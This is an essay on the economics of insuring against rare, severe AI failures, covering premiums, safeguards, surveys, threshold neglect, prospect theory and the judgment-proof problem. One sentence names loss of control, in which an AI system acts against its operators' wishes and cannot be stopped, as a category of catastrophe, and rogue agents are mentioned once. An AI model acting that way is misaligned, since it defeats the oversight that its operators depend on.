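# Why organizations underinsure against rare AI failures that have not happened yet

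## Insurance, safeguards and AI failures without precedent

An organization can prepare for a rare disaster by buying insurance, which pays for the damage afterwards, or by spending money to make the disaster less likely or less harmful. Households often do neither. Many go without flood or earthquake insurance, buy it after a disaster strikes, and drop it after some quiet years. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) may be repeating this pattern with severe AI failures. These are accidents or misuse involving an AI system that are unlikely in any given year but would cause billions of dollars in losses or many deaths. Few of these companies seem to have bought insurance written for AI, and many admit that their controls over AI are immature. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how insurance works and partly on who would pay for an AI disaster.

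### What a policy costs

The buyer of an insurance policy pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. The premium is based on the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a thousand warehouse owners each have a 1 in 100 chance a year of a fire costing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per owner, and an insurer that covers all of them can expect about ten fires and $10 million in claims a year. If it charged each owner only $10,000, it would have nothing left for staff, profit, or the capital it must hold against a bad year. Insurers add an amount called the loading to pay for these. With a loading of 50% of the expected loss, each owner pays $15,000.

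On average, then, insurance costs buyers more than it returns. They accept this because they would rather pay a steady $15,000 than face a small chance of losing the warehouse.

A policy limit is the most that an insurer will pay under one policy, whatever the damage. Take-up is the share of potential buyers who hold a policy. Even when take-up is high, insurance can provide very little protection if the limits are low.

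### A worked example

Take a company whose AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The probability is an illustration and nobody's estimate. The size has a counterpart in the literature: Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage that could wipe several trillion dollars off economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI.)

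A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year. Full insurance with a 50% loading costs $150 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the probability, to 1 in 2,000, reduces the expected loss to $50 million a year. After paying for the safeguard, the company is $30 million a year better off in expectation.

| What the company does | Yearly spending | Expected loss it still bears | Total |
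|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Full insurance | $150 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Safeguard | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Both, if the insurer lowers the premium to match | $95 million | $0 | $95 million |

The safeguard pays for itself even if the company cares only about average costs, whereas the reason to buy insurance alone is to avoid ruin. The last row assumes that the insurer can see the safeguard, trusts it and cuts the premium from $150 million to $75 million. If the insurer cannot check the safeguard, the premium stays at $150 million, and a fully insured company that spends $20 million on safety gets nothing back for it. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists it among the obstacles to insuring AI, because insurers struggle to verify how a business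 manages its systems.

At the same loading, a policy limited to the first $1 billion of the harm would cost only $1.5 million a year, but it would leave $99 billion uncovered. A count of insured companies would still include this one.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the company would have to pay for the harm. That is a large assumption when the harm is $100 billion, and one of the main disputes depends on whether it is true.

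### Two kinds of protection, two kinds of company

A safeguard is spending that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. For AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) recommends rules on which decisions need a person's approval, monitoring that flags odd behavior as it happens, and a record of every action an agent takes. Another safeguard is red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately attacking it.

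An organization can have good insurance but poor safeguards, or the reverse. One executive whom Deloitte interviewed discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running, a problem that even a generous insurance policy would not have fixed. Another company might test its models exhaustively and still find no insurer willing to cover more than a small fraction of the damages it could owe. Low take-up of insurance therefore does not by itself show that a company is careless about preventing harm, and there may be no one able to compensate victims even when a company has spent heavily on safety.

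The type of company also matters. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the models, and far more businesses use them to write reports, answer customers or run parts of their operations. Trout and colleagues place a third group between them, the firms that build agents on other companies' models. Any of these companies can suffer a first-party loss, which is damage to its own systems, data, operations or reputation, such as when an agent wipes its owner's customer database. It can also face liability to a customer, business partner or stranger whom its AI has harmed.

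Contracts shift some of that liability away from developers. Jia and colleagues note that the terms of generative AI services usually include waivers, which leave the business serving the customer responsible for what goes wrong. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* points out that such a business is legally responsible for the model's output even though it cannot see how the developer trained the model. But a waiver binds only the parties who accept it. A severe failure could harm people who never dealt with either company, and they could bring claims directly against the developer.

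Developers already face large claims of more ordinary kinds. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its training data. The suit arose from how the company gathered that data, not from an accident or a misuse of the system. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies struggle to buy as much cover as they would like. Some have considered self-insuring instead, by setting aside investors' money.

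### Why there is no loss record

Trout and colleagues name three kinds of severe failure: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the collapse of critical infrastructure such as power or payments; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Insurers have no history of claims from any of them.

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Erin Kenneally, who heads DLTASKOP, a firm that aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, classified 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), a small cluster of them involved deaths, consequences for national security or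 failures that could strike many insured companies at once. Kenneally thinks conventional insurance would struggle to absorb such losses. These records suggest where larger losses might come from, but an actuary cannot use them to calculate the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe.

Waiting longer would help only a little in estimating the risk. A decade will pass without a failure about 99% of the time if the true chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and about 90% of the time if it is 1 in 100. Ten years without a failure therefore do little to distinguish the two, even though the expected loss is $100 million a year at the lower chance and $1 billion at the higher.

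AI also won't stay the same for ten years. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They also see the worst incidents growing more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits by 2025. A loss record from older systems may therefore be a poor guide to newer ones. AI losses could also occur together, unlike warehouse fires, which mostly happen one at a time, because more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer with a thousand customers might in effect be covering three large risks.

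Jia and colleagues suggest using simulations in place of historical data. Trout and colleagues would use tests of the AI systems themselves, much as insurers of computer networks use the results of staged break-ins. Either method would give underwriters a number, but they could not yet check it against real cases of a failure that has never happened.

### What companies buy, want and control

There seems to be no published survey of how many companies buy AI-specific insurance. The closest substitute is Kenneally's judgment in November 2026 that "most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies." Kenneally's firm has a commercial interest in the growth of this market, but other evidence points the same way. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". The products are also very new.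 Risk & Insurance lists three specialized insurers with standalone policies, including Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025, and Testudo, which followed in January 2026. HSB introduced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized companies in March 2026. According to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*, the broker Aon finds that insurers are mainly changing policy wording and offering selective products, not creating a broad new class of cover. AI use appears to be far more common than AI-specific insurance, with 88% of respondents to a 2025 McKinsey survey reporting regular use in at least one business function.

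Yet companies say they want the insurance. In February 2025, Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who influence their organizations' insurance decisions, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover for the risks of generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more than their current insurance costs to get it. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, commissioned the survey.

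There are other reasons to discount the result. The survey included only organizations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, so it left out those most likely to refuse. Respondents answered a hypothetical question without having to pay anything, and the study itself calls their willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution. Among the smallest firms, fewer than 40% said they would pay the extra 10%.

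Paying 10% more would also buy little protection against a catastrophe. A company that spends $5 million a year on insurance would pay another $500,000. At a 50% loading and odds of 1 in 1,000, that buys a limit of about $333 million, a third of 1% of the harm in the worked example. Respondents mainly wanted cover for cyberattacks and for liability to customers and suppliers. The survey is therefore decent evidence that businesses want insurance against troubles they can already picture, but weak evidence that they want it against a disaster nobody has seen.

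Jia and colleagues found that firms that rated a past AI failure as severe showed more demand for cover, while frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise it. This resembles homeowners buying flood insurance after a flood. The same pattern would appear if the firms with the riskiest systems both failed badly and knew they needed insurance, and Jia and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind. More than 60% of medium-to-large firms also believed that their current policies covered generative AI, which gives them a reason not to buy more cover. Some may be right, because an ordinary policy that neither names nor excludes AI can still provide protection, known as silent cover. However, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes how insurers have begun to withdraw from covering AI.

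Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, believes businesses recognize their exposure to AI risks but expects conversations about potential losses and insurance budgets to be difficult (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

Most of the figures on safeguards come from parties that sell advice. Deloitte, whose business includes consulting on AI, surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21% reported a mature model for governing AI agents. About as many, 23%, said their companies already made at least moderate use of agents, and a company without agents has little need for rules about them. But 74% expected to reach that level of use within two years, and the concern is that use could triple without governance keeping up. Respondents also rated their own companies, with no outside check on what counted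 as "mature".

The *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Survey* (2026) by Gallagher, an insurance broker that sells both cover and advice on risk, found that 63% of companies used AI in their operations and that fewer than half of those had risk-management processes in place. *AI Adoption Accelerates as Governance and Risk Lag* (2026) reports that adoption of measures to reduce the risk ranged from 43% to 56%. It also reports that one in five respondents from the insurance industry knew of a client with an AI-related loss in the past year, and that insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

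Trout and colleagues compare Deloitte's 21% with a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, judged their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate. But "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and the two surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap between the figures overstates the disagreement. All of these surveys describe how ordinary businesses manage everyday errors. None measured what AI developers spend on preventing the severe failures described above.

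### Four explanations

There are four competing accounts of this situation. The first is that decision-makers treat a probability as small as 1 in 1,000 as zero, so they never consider the loss. The second is that companies understand the risk well enough but would not bear most of the loss, because they would go bankrupt before paying it or expect the government to step in. The third is that companies would buy the cover if they could, but insurers will not sell it in useful amounts or at a reasonable price. The fourth is that no one has shown a shortfall, since existing policies, companies' own funds and their safeguards may together already provide reasonable protection.

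## The view that very small probabilities are treated as zero

Since the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues have argued that most people without disaster insurance never weighed the risk. Once an event seems unlikely enough, people treat its probability as zero, a habit known as threshold neglect. Someone whose threshold is 1 in 500 will consider a 1 in 100 flood but ignore a 1 in 1,000 flood, even one that would do a hundred times the damage.

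The idea grew out of the puzzle of why many homeowners don't insure against disasters. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) describes interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of whom had insurance. Many knew nothing about the available insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or what it would cost them. A surprisingly large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster, so reliance on aid doesn't explain why they lacked insurance. Price wasn't the obstacle either, since flood insurance sold poorly even when the government paid 90% of the premium.

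### The urn experiments

Interviews with homeowners cannot isolate the effect of probability, because insured and uninsured homeowners differ in many other ways. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, studied the decision in a laboratory, where they could vary the probability of a loss while keeping the expected loss the same. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, describes the design. Subjects imagined several urns, each with 1,000 balls, some blue and the rest red. They lost points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance for 1 point. One urn had 1 blue ball and a loss of 1,000 points, another had 5 blue balls and a loss of 200 points, and the series ran up to an urn with 250 blue balls and a loss of 4 points. A longer version added a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points and an even chance of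 losing 2 points.

In every urn the expected loss was 1 point, the same as the price of the insurance, so there was no loading. A person who dislikes risk should buy at that price every time, and should most want to insure against the 1,000-point loss. The subjects instead bought most often against the likely, small losses, and bought less often as the probability of a loss fell.

Imaginary points may not reveal people's real preferences, so the researchers also built a computer farming game that lasted about five hours. Players chose crops, fertilizers and insurance against five natural hazards, and their earnings in the game determined their pay. Insurance against each hazard cost $500, slightly more than the expected loss of $495. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports that 73% of players insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing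 $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm.

The 1977 paper discusses two explanations, both at odds with the standard economic theory of insurance. One is that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points hurts less than a thousand times as much as losing 1 point. (Economists call this a utility function that is convex over losses.) Suppose that pain grows with the square root of the loss. Paying 1 point for insurance then causes 1 unit of pain. Going uninsured causes an average of 0.5 units with the 1 in 4 urn, but only about 0.03 units with the 1 in 1,000 urn. Someone who feels losses this way has little reason to insure at all, and the least reason to insure against the rare, large loss.

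The other explanation is threshold neglect, in which people treat probabilities below some level as zero. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that this is sensible, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could get nothing done if they worried about every elevator that might fall and every dam that might burst. Their laboratory subjects and survey respondents said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards.

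Subjects also tended to see insurance as an investment. Someone who insures against frequent small losses makes claims and feels that the premium has bought something. The urn results could therefore partly reflect a liking for payouts, which would produce the same pattern even in people who had fully considered the rare loss.

### When finding out costs more than it is worth

Threshold neglect is not necessarily a mistake. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) shows how a rational buyer could end up ignoring a rare risk because finding out its true probability takes time, effort or money. The paper assumes that people maximize expected utility, meaning that they judge how good each possible outcome would be, weight that value by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

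Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, an earlier draft on the same idea, go through the steps. A buyer with wealth *W* could suffer a loss *L*, and knows how large it would be. The buyer does not know its probability *p*, or the premium *z* for each dollar of cover. Insurers know *p* and charge *z* = *p*(1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the loading as a share of the expected loss. Learning *p* and *z* costs the buyer an amount *S* in money, time or worry. The buyer has three options:

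- **Ignore insurance.** If the probability is *p*, expected utility is *p*·U(*W* − *L*) + (1 − *p*)·U(*W*). The buyer averages this over all the values of *p* that seem possible.
- **Search, then decide.** The buyer pays *S*, learns *p* and *z*, and chooses the amount of cover *I* that maximizes *p*·U(*W* − *S* − *L* + *I* − *zI*) + (1 − *p*)·U(*W* − *S* − *zI*). The best amount may be zero.
- **Buy at once.** The buyer skips the search and takes a policy from the first insurer that comes along.

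The buyer cannot know in advance what a search will find, so they work out the best decision for each combination of *p* and *z* that seems possible and weight each result by how likely that combination seems. Searching makes sense only if this average is better than the result of either ignoring insurance or buying it immediately.

The threshold can come from the effort of comparing policies, as a hypothetical homeowner illustrates. The owner has $300,000, including a $200,000 house with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction each year. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (logarithmic utility), the owner would pay up to about $329 a year to remove this risk. Full cover with a 50% loading costs $300, so insurance leaves the owner only $29 better off. If comparing policies takes an evening that the owner values at $100, it is rational not to insure. At a 1 in 100 chance, the gain rises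 to about $278, which is worth the evening. The owner behaves as if there were a threshold between the two probabilities, without believing that the smaller one is zero.

One weakness of this argument is that the model covers a single decision, whereas a homeowner who searches once may keep the policy for ten years. Gains of $29 a year over that time would easily outweigh one evening of searching. The rational version works best when searching takes a lot of effort or the owner has to repeat it often.

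Under the model, many people could also skip the search. An insurer's premium reflects the probability of a loss, so a cautious buyer who trusts the market can just pay it. Kunreuther and Pauly concede that people often don't behave this way, and most of the reasons they suggest involve little careful calculation. Some buyers expect to be the one customer who gets overcharged, and a persistent sales agent may confirm their suspicion that the markup is large. Others think "it cannot happen to me," and many never ask about probabilities. In an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber that Kunreuther and Pauly cite, only 22% of subjects looked for probabilities when evaluating risky managerial decisions. In another experiment, people judging the safety of a chemical plant reacted in much the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk and a 1 in 10 million risk.

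### From homeowners to AI companies

The search-cost model fits a small business that uses AI fairly well. Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, and a lawyer could easily charge more than that to work out whether the retailer's existing policies cover such a loss.

Kunreuther and Pauly also found that people often don't investigate cover for a rare event when insurers remove it from a broad policy and sell it as an extra. Businesses with silent cover for AI have not had to make this decision so far, but as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies and offer separate ones, each business has to decide whether the separate cover is worth investigating.

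For a large developer, by contrast, the cost of studying the risk is trivial compared with the stakes. In the worked example, with $100 billion at stake, a $20 million safeguard left the company $30 million a year better off. A $2 million study of the risk would therefore pay for itself within a year if it had better than a 1 in 15 chance of persuading the company to adopt such a safeguard when it would otherwise have skipped it. If a developer like this would bear the loss and still hasn't studied the risk, search costs cannot explain why, and inattention is the only explanation left within this theory.

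A fair objection is that the model assumes anyone who pays for the information gets it, when no study can reveal the true probability of a disaster without precedent. Still, the developer only needs to judge whether the yearly chance is above 1 in 2,500, the point at which the $20 million safeguard becomes worth buying. This may be hard, but the difficulty is a reason to look at whatever evidence exists rather than assume the chance is zero.

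Inattention also seems less likely in a company with a risk department than in a homeowner. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) write in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* that both companies and individuals often fail to protect themselves against rare catastrophes, but the experiments above studied individuals deciding alone.

### Later experiments disagree

The urn result has not replicated reliably, even for individuals. Hershey and Schoemaker asked similar questions in 1980 and got a markedly different result. In 1994 Loubergé and Outreville suspected that the order of the questions explained the difference. When they shuffled the questions and asked them one at a time, people preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. When they grouped the questions in order of probability, as the 1977 experiment had, between 40% and 60% of people bought insurance for each risk,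 with no clear trend.

Theil then gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire that dropped the urns. It described probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand and stated the losses in money. At a premium equal to the expected loss, the students' choices ran in the opposite direction to those in the farming game:

| Chance of loss | Bought insurance in the farming game (1977) | Preferred insurance in Theil's questionnaire (2000) |
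|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59.0% |
| 1% | 45% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 52% | 41.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 36.8% |
| 25% | 73% | 28.2% |

Theil concludes that the 1977 preference was an artifact of the experiment's design. After pooling the answers of 491 people from four groups, Theil found that choices varied with how the questions expressed probabilities and losses, and that grouping the questions made no detectable difference. Four groups are too few to settle the matter, since they also differed in country, language and instructions. The farming game is also harder to dismiss than the urn experiments, because it used dollars and affected players' pay.

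In a 2009 experiment by three economists, subjects bought more insurance when losses were less likely, with the expected loss and the loading held constant. The subjects first took a general-knowledge quiz, and nearly all of them earned $60 from it. They then faced 18 gambles in shuffled order and could insure against each. At the end, the experimenters picked one gamble at random and played it for real money. The economists concluded that where people do underinsure against catastrophes, low probability cannot be the only cause, although no one in the experiment could lose more than the $60 they had just earned.

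### Some ignore the risk and others overpay

Averages can hide people who ignore a risk completely. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked subjects to bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the bids split into two groups. Some people bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. A second experiment raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%. The split reappeared and did not go away with practice over 50 rounds.

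The people who bid zero look like good examples of threshold neglect. The high bidders are evidence against the view that neglect is the general rule, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, treat excessive fear as an error in its own right.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a similar split with larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. How worried people were mattered far more than how likely they thought the loss was. When the experimenters left the probability vague, making it a thousand times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. An earlier paper, *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002), likewise found that people's concern, not their judgment of the probability,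 determined whether they ignored the risk or overpaid.

If people insure because they are worried, as these results suggest, there may be no particular probability at which they stop paying attention. In *Black swan protection*, Morone and Ozdemir (2012) looked for such a cutoff in an experiment with 96 people and found no specific one. Among subjects who were offered insurance at a price equal to the expected loss, 79% accepted it against a 1% chance of losing everything they had earned in the experiment. Others had to name the most they would pay. They offered an average of 136 units of the experiment's currency when the chance of loss was 1% and 131 when it was 0.5%, although the expected loss was never more than 5 units. The method may have inflated these offers, because the computer drew the price at random between zero and a subject's entire earnings.

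Nobody knows the chance of a severe AI failure, so evidence on vague probabilities is especially relevant. In the 2012 experiment by Schade and colleagues, fewer people refused to pay anything for insurance when the probability was vague, and those willing to pay offered more. This suggests that uncertainty about AI should make threshold neglect less common, if people are thinking about the risk at all.

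That proviso is the best defense of the threshold view. Experimenters usually tell people that a loss is possible, give them some idea of its probability and ask what they want to do about it. In ordinary life nobody asks them, and the interviews with homeowners suggest that many never ask themselves. People may therefore insure sensibly in a laboratory and still go without flood insurance at home. The farming game supports this reading a little, because its players also had to think about crops and fertilizers.

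The same defense makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any neglect of a risk outside the laboratory to inattention, and any sensible choice inside it to the experimenter's question. Kunreuther and Pauly's own later work also limits how widely the theory applies. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, they told participants the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and let them buy insurance over several periods. In that experiment, 63% of participants made choices consistent with expected utility theory.

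Even a minority of buyers who ignore the risk could still matter a great deal in AI. In a large flood insurance market, people who ignore the risk and people who overpay partly cancel out in the average. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so if managers at just one ignore the risk, the public could be exposed to a catastrophe, however cautious the others are.

### The opposite prediction from prospect theory

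Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is probably the best-known psychological account of risky choices, and it predicts that people give small probabilities too much weight. Their 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss as if it were about 8 in 1,000. Under the theory, each additional unit of loss also hurts less than the one before. Together, these effects imply that a typical person would pay up to about 4.4 points to insure the 1 in 1,000 urn but only about 1 point to insure the 1 in 4 urn. This is close to the reverse of what the 1977 subjects did, and it fits the results from Theil and the 2009 experiment much better.

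The theory predicts behavior poorly at still smaller probabilities. Under the 1992 estimates, a 1 in 1 million chance gets about 72 times its proportional weight, and this ratio grows as the probability shrinks. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, show that with such weights people would fully insure against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at unfair prices. They point out that people actually overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. *Rediscovering risk* likewise cautions that "all bets are off" for the weighting curve near zero.

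Prospect theory may also help explain why people split into two groups. Kunreuther, Sanderson and Vetschera show in *Prospect Theory and Insurance Behavior* that someone who follows the theory will choose either full cover or none. In the theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so paying a moderate premium and keeping a moderate loss is never the best choice. Two people who differ only slightly in how they weigh a probability can therefore make opposite decisions.

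How people learn about a risk also affects how much weight they give it. Prospect theory's finding that people overweight small probabilities comes mostly from experiments that state the odds. When Barron and Erev instead had people choose repeatedly between two unknown options and see the results, rare losses had too little influence on their choices. AI companies are learning about severe failures in much the same way, through daily use of systems that have not yet caused one. Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, conclude that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory satisfactorily explains why people underinsure against catastrophes.

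### Young companies and optimistic founders

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this psychology to AI developers. It argues that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophic risks, and that the AI industry is especially prone to them because it is young and has many startups with overconfident, optimistic founders. It names three biases: overconfidence, availability and the winner's curse. Cristian Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit if developers bought more cover, although it did not fund the research.

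Good evidence shows that expertise does not protect people from overconfidence. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. AI researchers could easily make similar errors about systems that are only months old.

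Availability means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, researchers removed some of the causes from a diagram of why a car might fail to start. Experienced car mechanics were about as poor as laypeople at noticing that causes were missing. A developer's list of possible disasters could have similar gaps, since no severe AI failure has happened to remind anyone of what is missing. But availability can also make people too afraid. Slovic and colleagues observed in 1978 that people reacted strongly to unlikely nuclear accidents, which they knew mainly from news reports of breakdowns and near-disasters. A vivid public debate about AI catastrophe could have the same effect.

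The winner's curse comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Something similar can happen with risk. Suppose ten teams estimate how dangerous a new AI system would be, and some guess too high and others too low. The teams that guess too low are the most likely to build it. The teams that build it will then be too optimistic on average, even if the ten estimates were right on average.

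None of these biases requires anyone to treat a small probability as zero. Suppose a founder believes the yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm is 1 in 100,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. The founder will put the expected loss at $1 million a year and, after careful thought, reject a $20 million safeguard. Threshold neglect would lead to the same decision, but this founder needs better evidence about the risk, not a reminder that it exists.

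Optimism seems the better explanation of the two for why the leading developers hold little insurance, because their leaders have plainly noticed the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing a statement is easy, though, and doesn't show whether the people who set a company's safety budget or renew its insurance ever estimated the risk.

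## The view that organizations would not bear the loss

A company can judge the chance of a disaster correctly and still decide not to prevent it, because other people would suffer most of the damage. This can happen even if no one is biased or inattentive.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, about 30% of its prospectus covered what could go wrong. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) finds that the topics include catastrophic risk and rogue agents, and objects that Anthropic presents them as possible harms to itself, not to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so any company would probably have written it that way. Still, a company that writes this much about catastrophe is not treating its probability as zero.

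### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person stands to lose $30,000, the same as if the harm were only $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

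Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, models how a company's limited assets affect the care it takes. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm, and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*. The company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)·min(*y*, *h*), because it cannot pay more than it has. When *y* is smaller than *h*, extra care saves the company less than it saves society, so the company takes too little care.

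Suppose the company in the worked example, with its 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, has only $10 billion to lose. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million. The safeguard that halves the probability saves society $50 million a year and the company only $5 million. Since the safeguard costs $20 million, the company declines it, even if its managers understand the risk perfectly. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had at least $40 billion to lose.

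Insurance is an even worse deal for this company. Even with no loading, full cover costs $100 million a year, and $90 million of that pays for harm the company would otherwise leave to its victims. If the company bought only $10 billion of cover, the money would go to the victims and the company would still be bankrupt. Only cover above roughly $90 billion would save any of its own assets.

Shavell shows that a company that cares only about average costs will never buy liability insurance if the possible harm exceeds its assets. A risk-averse company will buy it only if its assets exceed a critical level. In this example, that level is about $50 billion if the company's utility is the square root of its wealth, one standard way to model risk aversion.

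All of these figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. *Tort law* lets people sue for such harm, but *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that current US law requires victims to prove negligence. This gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful, because it isn't liable if it takes the level of care the law demands. If a court would expect the safeguard, installing it saves the company the full $10 million a year. That still doesn't justify spending $20 million, but the safeguard now pays for itself at $20 billion of assets instead of $40 billion. The advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to expect, which is difficult with AI systems that are only months old.

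A small effect also works in the other direction. Money that a judgment-proof company spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims after an accident, so care costs the company slightly less than it appears to. Shavell notes that this effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the example, it is worth about $10,000 a year.

Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that judgment-proofness affects real industries as well as theoretical models. One of these is Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas producers. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) introduces that study by explaining that a company may take large risks if bankruptcy would cancel the damages it owes.

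### Developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars

The largest AI developers have far more than $10 billion to lose. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are worth trillions. Trout asked in 2025 whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability. The four largest easily could, while smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors, and their growth since then has made survival more likely.

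Trout concluded that judgment-proofness is not the main problem among the leading developers. This was surprising because Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, had argued that AI creates an "extreme judgment-proof problem". The size of the losses helps reconcile the two papers. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. The harm in the worked example is five times as large, and the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that an AI catastrophe could cost as much as, or even more than, the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.

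| Size of the harm | Share borne by a company with $10 billion to lose | Share borne by a company with $300 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 30% |
| $16 trillion | 0.06% | 2% |

A company with $300 billion to lose would gain the full $50 million a year from the safeguard, so judgment-proofness can't explain why such a company would decline it. The argument applies again if the loss is around $1 trillion, because that is more than the company could pay.

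Which of these rows matters most depends on where most of the expected harm comes from. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Nobody knows the real odds, but as an illustration, suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. The rarer disaster accounts for $1 billion of the $1.1 billion in expected annual harm. A developer with $300 billion to lose would bear only about 12% of the total expected harm.

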